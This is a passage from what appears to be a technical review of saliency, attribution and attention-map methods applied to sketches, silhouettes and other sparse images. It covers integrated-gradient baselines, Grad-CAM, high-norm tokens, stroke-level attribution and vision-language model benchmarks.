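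In the small example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which equals the full increase in the output. The credits of all pixels always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

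The problem for sparse images is the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in front of the integral. Let 0 be black and 1 be white. If the baseline is black, then $x'_i = 0$ everywhere, so a pixel of black ink has $x_i - x'_i = 0 - 0 = 0$ and gets no credit, however large the integral is. If the baseline is white, the ink has a difference of $-1$ and can receive credit, but every pixel of white paper has $1 - 1 = 0$ and gets none.

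Suppose a black silhouette of a cat on white paper scores 0.80 for "cat", and a blank sheet, black or white, scores 0.01. By completeness, the attributions sum to 0.79 with either blank sheet as the baseline. All of that total goes to the paper around the cat if the baseline is black, and to the cat if the baseline is white.

| Baseline | Credit for the black cat | Credit for the white paper | Pictures along the path |
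|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Exactly zero | All of it | A black cat on a sheet that brightens from black to white |
| White | All of it | Exactly zero | A cat that darkens from white to black on a white sheet |
| Mid-grey | Possible everywhere | Possible everywhere | A grey sheet on which the cat darkens and the paper brightens |
| Blurred copy | Near the outline only | Near the outline only | A soft-edged cat that sharpens |

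From the first map alone, a reader would conclude that the model relies on the background, and from the second alone, that it relies on the body. Yet both maps may well reflect the contrast across the outline, with the credit assigned to one side or the other. The blurred baseline, an apparent compromise, also gives zero credit deep inside the silhouette, because the blurred picture is as black there as the original. With that baseline, the map would mark only the outline regardless of how the model processed the image.

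Sundararajan and colleagues call the black image the natural baseline for object recognition and advise developers to check that it scores close to zero. Here that check doesn't help choose a baseline, since the black sheet and the white sheet both pass. Later writers noticed that a black baseline undervalues dark objects in photographs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels get no credit although they almost certainly contribute to the answer. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that a black baseline gives the lesion close to zero importance in skin images, where black is strongly associated with melanoma. In a silhouette, the affected pixels are the entire object rather than one object among others in a photograph.

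*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant baseline makes its own colour unimportant by definition. It proposes expected gradients, a method that averages over many baselines drawn from a set of images. For sparse images, one still has to choose the set. If it consists of photographs, the path from baseline to input passes through blends of a photograph and a drawing, which are hardly a natural way to remove the drawn object. If it consists of drawings on white paper, the corners are white in nearly all of them and get almost no credit, much as with a white baseline. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists other options, such as random pixels or the image most distant from the input, and concludes that each has advantages and disadvantages.

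The default baseline is an input of all zeros. In the many programs that subtract the average colour of the training images before the picture enters the network, that input is a mid-grey image rather than a black one. Two testers who both report "a zero baseline" can therefore get very different maps of the same silhouette. The safest course is probably to compute the map with black, white and grey baselines and trust only what holds for all three, such as a difference between the regions around the ears and the tail.

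### Grad-CAM and thin lines

Grad-CAM avoids the baseline by working at a deep layer instead of at the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, where each filter $k$ has produced a small grid of responses $A^k$. The method first finds out how strongly the category score depends on each filter, by averaging the gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid, and then adds up the grids with those weights:

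$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The ReLU sets a cell to 0 if its total counts against the category. If one filter contributes 2 to a cell and another contributes $-1.5$, the map shows 0.5. A cell with only the $-1.5$ contribution shows 0, the same as a cell with no contributions. The program then enlarges the grid $L^c$ to the size of the picture and displays it as a heat map.

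In ResNet-50, the cells of the map before the ReLU add up to the category score, apart from a constant, because the network averages each filter's responses over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages. But the last grid has only 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide. In a small drawing, the tip of an ear, the fold inside it and the top of the head may all fall into one cell and get the same value. Enlarging the grid produces a smooth blob that seems centred on something, but it adds no information about which lines the score depended on.

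This matters less for photographs, where "the head" is often a good enough answer. Each cell also draws on a much larger area of the picture than its own square, so a bright cell over blank paper may be responding to lines some distance away, and the map doesn't show which ones.

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got worse at earlier layers, whose filters respond to local patterns less closely tied to the category. To show fine detail, they introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a sharp one from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. Applied to a drawing, Guided Grad-CAM shows individual lines, but this sharpness comes entirely from the guided backpropagation map, which has a serious flaw.

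### Maps that copy the drawing

If a map explains what a trained network does, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the maps at each step. Second, they trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

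Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly along with the weights. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the higher layers became random, although those layers turn visual patterns into categories. Integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input fell in between. The numbers in their maps changed, but the outline of the object stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues compared some of the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which does not use any model, and the two looked much alike.

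If a saliency map merely detects edges, a careful reader may notice this in a photograph of a cat on a sofa, because the map also marks the seams of the sofa. In a line drawing of a cat, the only edges are the lines that form the cat, so the same kind of map will reproduce the cat and look like an excellent explanation. Integrated gradients with a white baseline always have this problem. The formula assigns zero to white paper for any network, even one with random weights, so the map can be non-zero only on the lines.

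The appearance of such a map is therefore not evidence of what the model relies on. Any information is in the relative values along the lines, such as whether the ears get more credit than the back. A tester can randomise the model's weights and see whether these relative values change. They should, but a map that depends on the weights may still rank the parts wrongly. The deletion test checks the ranking, subject to the reservations about fillers given earlier.

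### Combining attention across layers

For vision transformers, one attention map shows a single step of the mixing. By the last layer, the vector at the position of the cat's ear has already absorbed information from many other patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace the mixing back to the original patches. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads. Each layer also passes every vector on unchanged alongside the mixture, so rollout averages $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$ and then multiplies the layers together:

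$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

The rollout map is the row of $R$ for the classification token. It isn't specific to any category, so if a model scores a silhouette 0.40 for "cat" and 0.30 for "tent", the map is the same for both. The method also assumes that all heads matter equally and that a patch's contribution to the mixture is proportional to its weight. Earlier evidence suggests that the second assumption is wrong.

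Gradient-weighted attention corrects for some of this. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the category score with respect to that weight, keep only the positive products, and average over the $H$ heads. Starting from $R = I$, they update the map layer by layer:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\big(\nabla A^{(l)}_h \odot A^{(l)}_h\big)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(l)}R$$

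A large attention weight that the "cat" score does not depend on has a gradient near zero and drops out, so "cat" and "tent" get different maps. The method still measures the effect of small changes, so it has the same weakness as the plain gradient where the score is flat. The map has one cell per patch, or 14 by 14 for patches of 16 pixels, which is finer than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 but still too coarse to show whiskers.

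### Blank paper and high-norm tokens

The blank paper in a drawing causes another problem for attention maps. Large vision transformers tend to reuse patches of dull background for internal computation, and these patches then show up as bright spots in the map. Darcet and colleagues identified them by their norm, the length of the vector that the model outputs for a patch. In the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, about 2% of the patches had a norm roughly ten times that of the others. The difference emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

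To find out what the vectors contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers correctly predicted a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from ordinary vectors, but only 22.8% from high-norm ones. High-norm vectors worked better for identifying the object in the whole picture from a single patch vector. On a collection of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 79.1% with high-norm vectors and 17.1% with ordinary ones.

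The patches that turn into high-norm tokens closely resemble their four neighbours at the start of the network. A mostly blank drawing seems to offer many candidates. If 140 of its 196 patches are pure white, for example, their vectors are identical before the position embeddings are added. A transformer would then have many redundant patches in which to store information, and its attention map could show bright spots on blank paper, well away from any line.

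No one appears to have published a count of high-norm tokens on sketches or silhouettes. The idea that blank space leads to more of these tokens is only an inference from photographs, and it may not hold for sparse images. Photographs also contain a lot of sky and wall, yet only a few patches become high-norm tokens, so the number may depend on how much storage the model uses rather than on how much blank space there is. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) has the closest measurement, though it covers attention weights and not norms. It traced attention in transformers that compared pairs of objects. In DINOv2, attention to the background stayed fairly high through all the layers, and the paper suggests that the model might be using background tokens for the comparison.

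Results for photographs also vary by model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found high-norm tokens in small models as well as large ones. It also found that the spots in an attention map do not always have a high norm, since one patch dominated the attention map of the second-largest DINOv2 model without standing out in the map of norms. Two transformers that process images at several scales did not show the usual link between high norms and dull regions. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports substantial spots in the maps of CLIP and of DeiT III, a transformer trained on labelled images, but only a single suspicious patch in those of DINOv2. The CLIP result matters because several open vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder.

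Researchers also disagree about what the tokens store. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) proposes that they store background texture and structure. The main evidence comes from a language model that was asked to describe the patches that most strongly activate features learned from these tokens. Its descriptions mostly mentioned background and texture. But high-norm tokens sit on background patches, so the descriptions would mention background whatever the tokens stored. Drawings could help test the proposal, because blank paper has no texture. If high-norm tokens appeared there in the usual numbers, that would be evidence against the texture account.

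These spots can reverse the ranking of patches in an attention map. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranked the patches of photographs by their score with respect to the classification token in ViT-B/16, an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet. The highest-scoring patches were mostly background. Masking them, up to 70% of the image, did not reduce accuracy and in some cases raised it by about a point. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% instead reduced accuracy by as much as 60%.

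Darcet and colleagues add a few extra vectors, called registers, which belong to no patch and give the model somewhere else to store intermediate results. One register removed the visible spots, and they settled on four. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm background patches returned when its developers scaled training up to 7 billion parameters, and that registers dealt with them better than two alternatives. Registers normally require training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead locates the few neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activations in a finished model. To test sketches directly, a tester could count the high-norm tokens for one cat as a photograph, a silhouette and a line drawing, then use the same technique to edit the activations and see whether the map or the answer changes.

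### Maps for models that write their answers

With a vision-language model, the tester must first decide what the map should explain. As *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes, the output may be a string of tokens, a set of boxes or a corrected answer rather than a single category score. If a model answers "This is a line drawing of a cat", most of those words would follow from grammar whatever the picture showed.

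*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) singles out sensitive tokens, those whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the tester masks the whole image. Its method outperformed older ones by a smaller margin on question answering than on captioning, which the paper explains by noting that much of the text in an answer depends on reasoning and language habits rather than the picture. This is a sensible first step for drawings, because a token whose score barely changes when the whole image is masked can't be attributed to any region. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) instead holds the model's answer fixed and re-scores the same words while removing or restoring regions, so that changes in wording can't affect the measurement.

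When a model reasons at length before it answers, the image may influence the word "cat" directly, or it may influence an earlier sentence about pointed ears that then leads to "cat". *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) traces both routes, from the image, the question and earlier text to the chosen part of the answer. It also describes GLIMPSE, a 2025 method that spreads gradient-weighted attention across layers and then combines the maps of all the generated tokens.

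Many analyses still read the raw attention weights. Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, did so with flat, computer-generated figures, which are sparse images although they do not show everyday objects. Their benchmark has eight kinds of multiple-choice puzzle, such as mental rotation and paper folding. People averaged 80%, and the best models stayed below 50%. To find out whether a model's written reasoning is tied to the picture, they defined region-aligned attention:

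$$g_t = \sum_{p \in R_t} a_{t,p}, \qquad \mathrm{RAA} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T}{T}$$

Here $a_{t,p}$ is the share of reasoning token $t$'s attention that falls on patch $p$, and $R_t$ is the region the token refers to, such as the part of the picture showing option A for the "A" in "option A". The sum $g_t$ is the share of attention that falls in the right region, and RAA is its average over $T$ tokens. On 20 such tokens, taken from 20 puzzles spread over the tasks, the mean was 0.18, and the rest of the attention often went to the background.

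Twenty tokens is a small sample, and the mean RAA of 0.18 is hard to interpret on its own. If attention were even, RAA would equal the region's share of the image area, so 0.18 is poor for an option that fills a third of the image but good for one that fills a twentieth. Sinha and colleagues were also concerned about high-norm tokens, so they repeated the analysis with relative attention, which divides the weights for the question by the weights for a neutral instruction about the same image. This raised the mean only to 0.21.

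In a second analysis, of 200 puzzles, attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly, at 0.34 for raw attention and 0.41 for relative attention. On the 87 puzzles that the model solved, the correct option received an average share of 0.24 and the wrong ones 0.16. On the other 113, the chosen option received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17. Sinha and colleagues conclude that attention to the right place is necessary but not sufficient for correct reasoning. The correlation does not show that it is necessary, since the same pattern could arise if the model both attends more to the correct option and answers correctly more often on easier puzzles. They also report 35.7% accuracy on the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct option, which is lower than the 43.5% for all 200 and hard to reconcile with a positive correlation.

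*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) also supports the "not sufficient" half of the claim, describing cases in which the attention map marks the right region but the text gives that region the wrong attribute. The objection discussed earlier, that attention weights don't measure influence, also applies to all such readings of raw weights.

### Changing the attention to test it

The best reply to the objection is that testers can experiment on attention weights, as they can on pixels. They change the weights and watch the output instead of interpreting a bright spot. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, ran such experiments on ten recent vision-language models. They looked for visual attention sinks, which are image tokens outside the object in question that receive at least 100 times an equal share of the attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, about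 four such tokens received 66% of the attention on each image.

Attention depends on how well one token's query vector matches another's key vector ($q_i$ and $k_j$ in the formula given earlier). Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of one text token that attracts attention whatever its content. They therefore shifted only the sinks' keys, moving them along that direction to a typical value for image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended token was never on the object before the edit and was on it in 47% of the images afterward. Despite this change in the map, accuracy stayed at 73%, and the model gave the same answer 99% of the time. Most of the attention the sinks lost had gone to the text token. When Zhang and colleagues forced it onto the image instead, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still didn't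 improve.

In Gemma-4, a family in which most layers can attend only to nearby tokens, sinks look the same on a map and have similar keys, but they carry content of ordinary size. Editing them disturbed the output of the 12-billion-parameter version far more. Whether a bright, irrelevant patch matters therefore depends on the model and cannot be determined from the map alone. All of these tests used photographs.

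In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to drawings. They asked five open models questions such as where the handle of a cup is, and selected the three attention heads whose attention to the image was strongest and most concentrated. They measured concentration by spatial entropy, $-\sum_i \tilde{a}_i \log \tilde{a}_i$, where $\tilde{a}_i$ is patch $i$'s share of the attention on the image. This entropy is low when a few patches receive nearly all the attention. The combined map of the three heads overlapped the named part fairly well, although no one had trained the models to locate parts.

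The useful heads were near the middle of the network, between 35% and 65% of the way up depending on the language model. This affects how to read the *Mind's Eye* figures, because Sinha and colleagues averaged all the heads of the final layer when they analyzed the 200 puzzles. That average could look diffuse even if a few heads in earlier layers located the options precisely.

In a pilot test, Utintu and colleagues compared photographs, greyscale versions and sketches at three levels of abstraction. As the pictures became sparser, the maps marked the wrong places more often, but their entropy rose only a little. A compact bright spot on a sketch is therefore not evidence that the map marks the right place. They then switched off the three heads that their procedure had selected most often. The model's margin in favour of the correct answer to a question about location fell by 0.118, compared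 with 0.010 when they switched off other heads from the same layers. This shows that the selected heads influence answers about where a part is, but not whether the model needs them to name the object.

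## Measuring the influence of strokes and parts in drawings

Strokes are a more natural unit than pixels for analyzing a drawing, because people draw in strokes and most pixels are blank paper. A stroke is the line that a pen leaves between touching the paper and lifting off. The drawer chooses where it begins and ends, so it often matches a part with a name, such as an ear or a whisker. A tester can delete a stroke without choosing what to put in its place, because the paper beneath it is as white as the rest of the sheet. This is easy in digital sketches, which usually store each stroke as a list of points.

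A stroke isn't the same unit for everyone. One person may draw a cat's head and both ears in a single line while another lifts the pen five times, so deleting one stroke removes very different amounts of the drawing. The deletion may also leave gaps where other lines used to meet the stroke.

### Carrying gradients back to the pen

*What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks* (Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) adapts gradient maps to strokes. Most models take pixels as input, and the usual program for turning a list of points into pixels either inks each pixel or leaves it blank. This all-or-nothing step has no useful gradient, so a pixel's influence can't be traced back to the points that produced it.

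Their first method, stroke-level attribution, draws each stroke as a separate image $S_i$ and adds these images up to get the full sketch $X$. Addition has a gradient, but on its own it would give every stroke the same attribution. They therefore use a mask $\omega_i$ for each stroke, which is 1 on the pixels of that stroke and 0 elsewhere. For a model output $F$, the attribution is

$$A_i = \frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial X} \odot \omega_i$$

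where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is an ordinary gradient map cut up along the strokes. A long stroke covers more pixels than a short one, so it can collect a larger total simply because of its length.

The second method, partial-stroke attribution, replaces the drawing step with one that has a gradient all the way back to the points. For each pixel $p$, the program finds the distance $d(p)$ to the nearest drawn line and sets the amount of ink to

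$$X(p) = \sigma\big(2 - 5\,d(p)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A pixel on the line gets 0.88, one that is 0.4 pixels away gets 0.5, and one that is a full pixel away gets 0.05. Where the pen was in the air, the program adds a million to the distance, which leaves no ink. Moving a point $v_t$ slightly changes the distances, the distances change the ink, and the ink changes the output. The chain rule combines these effects:

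$$A_t = \sum_p \frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial X(p)} \cdot \frac{\partial X(p)}{\partial v_t}$$

Stroke-level attribution estimates the effect of making a stroke slightly fainter or darker, while partial-stroke attribution estimates the effect of moving a point slightly. Neither measures the effect of removing a stroke. The ink formula is almost flat two pixels from a line, so partial-stroke attribution can't predict the effect of moving an ear to the chin. Both methods also share the weaknesses of plain gradients, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that testers could replace the gradients with more elaborate pixel attributions.

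Their main experiment used a version of CLIP adapted to sketches to retrieve photographs that match a sketch. According to earlier work they cite, people tend to draw the most important parts of an object first. They ranked the strokes of each sketch by attribution and correlated this ranking with the order in which the person drew them. Across all sketches, the model ranked the one correct photograph first 15.3% of the time. With partial-stroke attribution, the figure was 17.6% for sketches with a correlation of at least 0.5 and 12.7% for those with a correlation of 0.1 or less. With whole-stroke attribution, the gap was smaller, at 16.4% against 13.8%.

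Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose the correlation as a warning sign that a retrieval is likely to fail. It may work for that purpose, but it is weak evidence that the same strokes are important to the model and the drawer. Many people start with the outline, which is also the longest stroke and so can collect the most gradient. A skilled drawer may also start with the outline and produce a sketch that is easier to match.

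They also tested the influence of strokes more directly by deleting them. For each sketch, they looked for the one short stroke whose removal did the most damage to a ResNet-18 trained on sketches. On TU-Berlin, a collection of sketches in 250 categories, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.5% with a length limit of 5 and to 68.5% with a limit of 15. On QuickDraw, a collection of about 50 million drawings from an online game, it fell from 67.2% to 65.7% and 64.5%. People start to notice missing strokes at a length of about 20. With the limit of 15, the network therefore failed on roughly one in twelve of the TU-Berlin sketches it had recognised after losing a stroke that people would hardly miss. The comparison doesn't include removing a random short stroke, so it doesn't show how unusual these strokes are.

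Two other results are harder to interpret. Deleting the strokes with the lowest attribution raised the share of shoe sketches matched to the right photograph from 33.4% to 36.1%, but the method had used the right photograph to compute the attributions. In another study, seven participants with some background in AI saw four sketches with their attributions and tried to pick the one that a classifier had recognised. They were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the study had no comparison group that saw only the drawings, so participants may have judged by how well each sketch was drawn rather than by the attributions.

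### Moving the strokes

*SketchXAI* (Qu, Gryaditskaya and colleagues, 2023) builds a classifier around strokes rather than adding an explanation to an existing classifier. Instead of pixels, the network receives each stroke's shape (its points, measured from a common origin), location (the coordinates of its first point) and place in the drawing order. It turns each of these into a vector, adds the three vectors for each stroke and passes the sums to a transformer. On QuickDraw's 345 categories, the small version of the network reached 85.93% accuracy, compared with 78.76% for ResNet-50 working from pixels.

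| Information about each stroke | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shape, location and order | 85.93% |
| Without order | 83.66% |
| Without location | 81.41% |
| Without shape | 31.04% |

Arrangement may matter more than the small loss without location suggests, because the shape of a stroke can also contain it. If someone draws a cat's head, ears and back in one line, the shape of that line includes how those parts are arranged. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the starting points, order and number of strokes already reveal a good deal about what someone drew, since guessing among 345 categories would be right only 0.3% of the time. Many people probably draw the same thing in much the same sequence, which a person looking at the finished drawing can't see.

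Qu and colleagues explain a model's decision by moving the strokes of a drawing. In the recovery task, a program scatters the strokes at random, then uses gradient descent to adjust their locations, but not their shapes, to raise the model's score for the original category. For example, the rays of a sun move back to positions around the circle. In the transfer task, the program starts from the intact drawing and moves the strokes towards a different category. For example, the seat of a chair becomes the head of a broom.

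This procedure tests relations between parts, which most attribution maps cannot do. But the final picture is only one of the arrangements that the network would score highly, and it may differ from whatever led to the original answer. The score can also rise with little improvement in the drawing. In one attempt to rebuild a tree, confidence rose from 32.81% to 95.45% after a single step, with hardly any visible change. The procedure can also get stuck. Given three circles to turn into a sun, it should have moved two of them off the sheet, but it removed one and left the other two competing.

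The transfer task uncovered a problem with the data. Qu and colleagues took 100 sketches from each of 30 categories and tried to turn them into every other category. Almost everything could become "bread", and when they replaced "bread" with "bus", almost everything could become "baseball bat". Many of the QuickDraw drawings labelled "bread" look like something else, such as a shirt, and some of the baseball bats look like knives. The hardest category to reach was "eye", where the drawings all look like eyes. A stroke's influence on the "bread" score therefore depends partly on the quality of the drawings labelled "bread".

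### Learning which segments can go

An older approach is to remove parts of a drawing and consider what is left. Muhammad, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Deep Sketch Abstraction*, point out that the effect of removing one part depends on which others remain. A gradient can't capture this dependence.

One method uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a program to keep or skip each five-point segment of a drawing. In the basic version, the program earns 1 for skipping a segment and loses 5 for keeping one. The last choice instead earns 100 if a classifier still recognises the drawing and loses 100 if not. A drawing with 65 points has 13 segments, so, ignoring a discount on later rewards, keeping everything earns $12 \times (-5) + 100 = 40$. Skipping six of the first twelve earns 76 if the drawing stays recognisable, while skipping all twelve and losing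 recognition earns $-88$. A refined version also takes into account how highly the classifier ranks the correct category after each choice.

The classifier sorted drawings into nine QuickDraw categories: cat, chair, face, fire truck, mosquito, owl, pig, purse and shoe. Muhammad and colleagues compared the refined version with random removal of a similar number of points.

| Version | Points left, on average | Accuracy, trained program | Accuracy, random removal |
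|---|---|---|---|
| Full sketch | 64.79 | 97.00% | |
| Level 1 | 51.31 | 88.20% | 85.00% |
| Level 2 | 43.33 | 80.80% | 74.60% |
| Level 3 | 39.48 | 70.40% | 64.20% |

The program had learned something about which segments are dispensable, but its lead over random removal never exceeded 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy stayed far above the 11% expected from guessing even when about 40% of the points were removed at random, so the drawings contain a lot of redundant information. Some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the broken lines, because the classifier was trained on complete drawings.

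A stroke's saliency value is the average probability of keeping its segments. For faces, the outer contour had the highest value, followed by the eyes and then the nose and mouth. For shoes, the contour mattered more than the laces. Muhammad and colleagues explain that many shoes in the dataset have no laces, so the ranking reflects how people tend to draw shoes. The ranking also depends on the other eight categories, because laces aren't needed to tell a shoe from a pig or a fire truck but might matter a great deal for telling a shoe from a slipper.

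### Asking a model which parts a sketch shows

Vision-language models can also be tested on whether they identify the parts that a person chose to draw. For *SEA*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) built CommonSketch, a dataset of 23,100 annotated sketches of 300 kinds of object, drawn by 12 volunteers who had 60 to 80 seconds per sketch. They used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to draft a list of the elements that people usually draw for each kind of object, such as a zebra's head, ears and stripes. Human annotators reviewed the lists and marked which elements each sketch contained.

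The annotators counted only what was drawn. They marked fur as absent from a cat drawn as a smooth outline, even though cats have fur. A model that answers from general knowledge about cats will get such cases wrong. Park and colleagues tested nine models, and the table shows six of them. Precision is the share of elements reported by the model that are actually drawn, and recall is the share of drawn elements that the model reports.

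| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.935 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.798 | 0.949 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.898 | 0.782 | 0.802 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.819 | 0.706 |
| PaliGemma2 3B | 0.673 | 0.809 | 0.624 |
| SmolVLM 500M | 0.808 | 0.346 | 0.526 |

These figures imply that about 64% of the listed elements were present, so always answering "present" would give an accuracy of about 0.64, which is higher than PaliGemma2 and SmolVLM achieved. They also imply that Molmo reported about 44% of the absent elements as present, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o. Molmo may be filling in what the object should have, or it may simply tend to answer yes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

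GPT-4o also had an advantage because the collection contains sketches it could already name. Park and colleagues used the model to caption every sketch, and if the caption didn't contain the right label, they discarded the sketch and had it redrawn.

Their score, SEA, measures how economically a sketch conveys its object. It combines $v$, the share of listed elements that a vision-language model finds in the sketch, with $P$, the probability that a CLIP-type classifier gives to the correct category. With their settings, and without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

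$$Z = P^{1.7}\,\ln\frac{1}{v}\,\tanh\!\Big(4\ln\frac{P}{v}\Big) - v^{0.8}(1-P)^{2.3} - 0.4\,(1-P)^{1.7}, \qquad \mathrm{SEA} = \tanh(2.2\,Z)$$

The first term is large when the classifier recognises a sketch with few elements, and negative when $v$ exceeds $P$. The other two terms penalise poor recognition. A baseball drawn in 8 seconds, with $v = 0.40$ and $P = 0.845$, scores 0.90. One drawn in 32 seconds, with $v = 0.60$ and $P = 0.88$, scores 0.66 because the extra elements barely raised $P$. On SEVA sketches of six kinds of object, the mean score rose from −0.56 at 4 seconds to 0.43 at 32 seconds, so most of the quickest sketches were too sparse to score well.

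People agreed with SEA's ranking of sketches in about 88% of cases, but Park and colleagues had shown them the sketches already in that order, which may have encouraged agreement. SEA also doesn't measure influence, since a model can correctly detect a cat's whiskers but use its ears to recognize it as a cat. To measure the whiskers' influence, a tester would have to delete their strokes and see whether $P$ changes.

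### Matching a drawing to a photograph

Models that can identify the parts of a sketch may still be unable to use the sketch to count objects in a photograph. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) gave models a photograph and a sketch and asked how many of the sketched objects the photograph contained. On photographs from COCO, which often show several kinds of object, GPT-4o was right 16.4% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 17.0%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right only 4.6% of the time, although it had identified the elements of sketches with an accuracy of 0.802 in Park and colleagues' test. The two tests used different sketches, but the contrast suggests that models have more difficulty connecting a drawing to a second picture than seeing what the drawing shows.

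Gupta and colleagues blame the training data. No large dataset combined sketches, photographs and written instructions, so they made one. A program cut objects out of photographs and turned them into sketches, which gave 600,000 training examples. A second stage added 215,000 examples of specific tasks. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on this dataset and called the result O3SLM.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5 7B | O3SLM 7B |
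|---|---|---|
| Counting in COCO photographs, mean over four sketch collections | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| Locating the sketched object, Sketchy collection | 3.5% | 19.4% |
| Retrieval, first photograph is of the right kind | 11.0% | 65.0% |

In the retrieval test, 5 of the 100 photographs matched each sketch, so guessing would score 5%. The improvement is large and extended to TU-Berlin sketches, a style absent from the training data, where O3SLM counted correctly 30.2% of the time.

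Missing sketch data can't be the whole explanation, however. When Gupta and colleagues skipped the first training stage, retrieval got worse but counting hardly changed. They also tested how well the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA could locate objects, and its accuracy was 4.2% with sketches from the Sketchy collection and 13.4% with written names. Sketches made the task harder, but the model was poor at it even with names. The corresponding version of O3SLM scored 21.3% with those sketches and 21.0% with names, so after training, sketches worked about as well as names.

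### Classifiers that learned from drawings

Much of the evidence on individual strokes comes from classifiers trained on sketches, and it may not apply to those trained on photographs. The networks of Muhammad and colleagues and of Qu and colleagues take a sequence of pen movements as input, which a photograph doesn't have. A ResNet-18 trained on sketches does take pixels as input, but its training images contain only lines, so it could not have learned to rely on textures such as fur.

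Park and colleagues note that the QuickDraw game ends a drawing as soon as a program guesses what it is, or when time runs out. Many of the drawings are therefore incomplete, stopping once that particular program could recognize them. Three classifiers trained on captioned images, including CLIP, gave the correct category a mean probability of 0.29 on QuickDraw, compared with 0.62 on TU-Berlin and 0.86 on CommonSketch. The stroke-based network of Qu and colleagues, trained on QuickDraw itself, named about 86% of its drawings correctly. Accuracy and mean probability are different measures, but the large gap suggests that training on these drawings lets a network use cues that the other classifiers lack.

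A fair comparison would show a sketch-trained classifier, a photograph-trained classifier and a group of people drawings with the same strokes deleted, and use drawings with an equal length of line removed elsewhere as a control, but none of these studies did this.

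## Testing shape against texture and colour

A line drawing of a cat has no fur, so tests on drawings can't show whether a model would rely on the outline or the fur if it had both. A photograph has both, but they point to the same object. Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict test to separate them, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and recording which of the two the model picks. Their finding that CNNs rely on texture and people on shape became one of the best-known claims about computer vision. Several newer studies dispute it, partly because they build the images differently and partly because they count the answers differently.

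### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface texture, so they often used a picture filled with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. They kept only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

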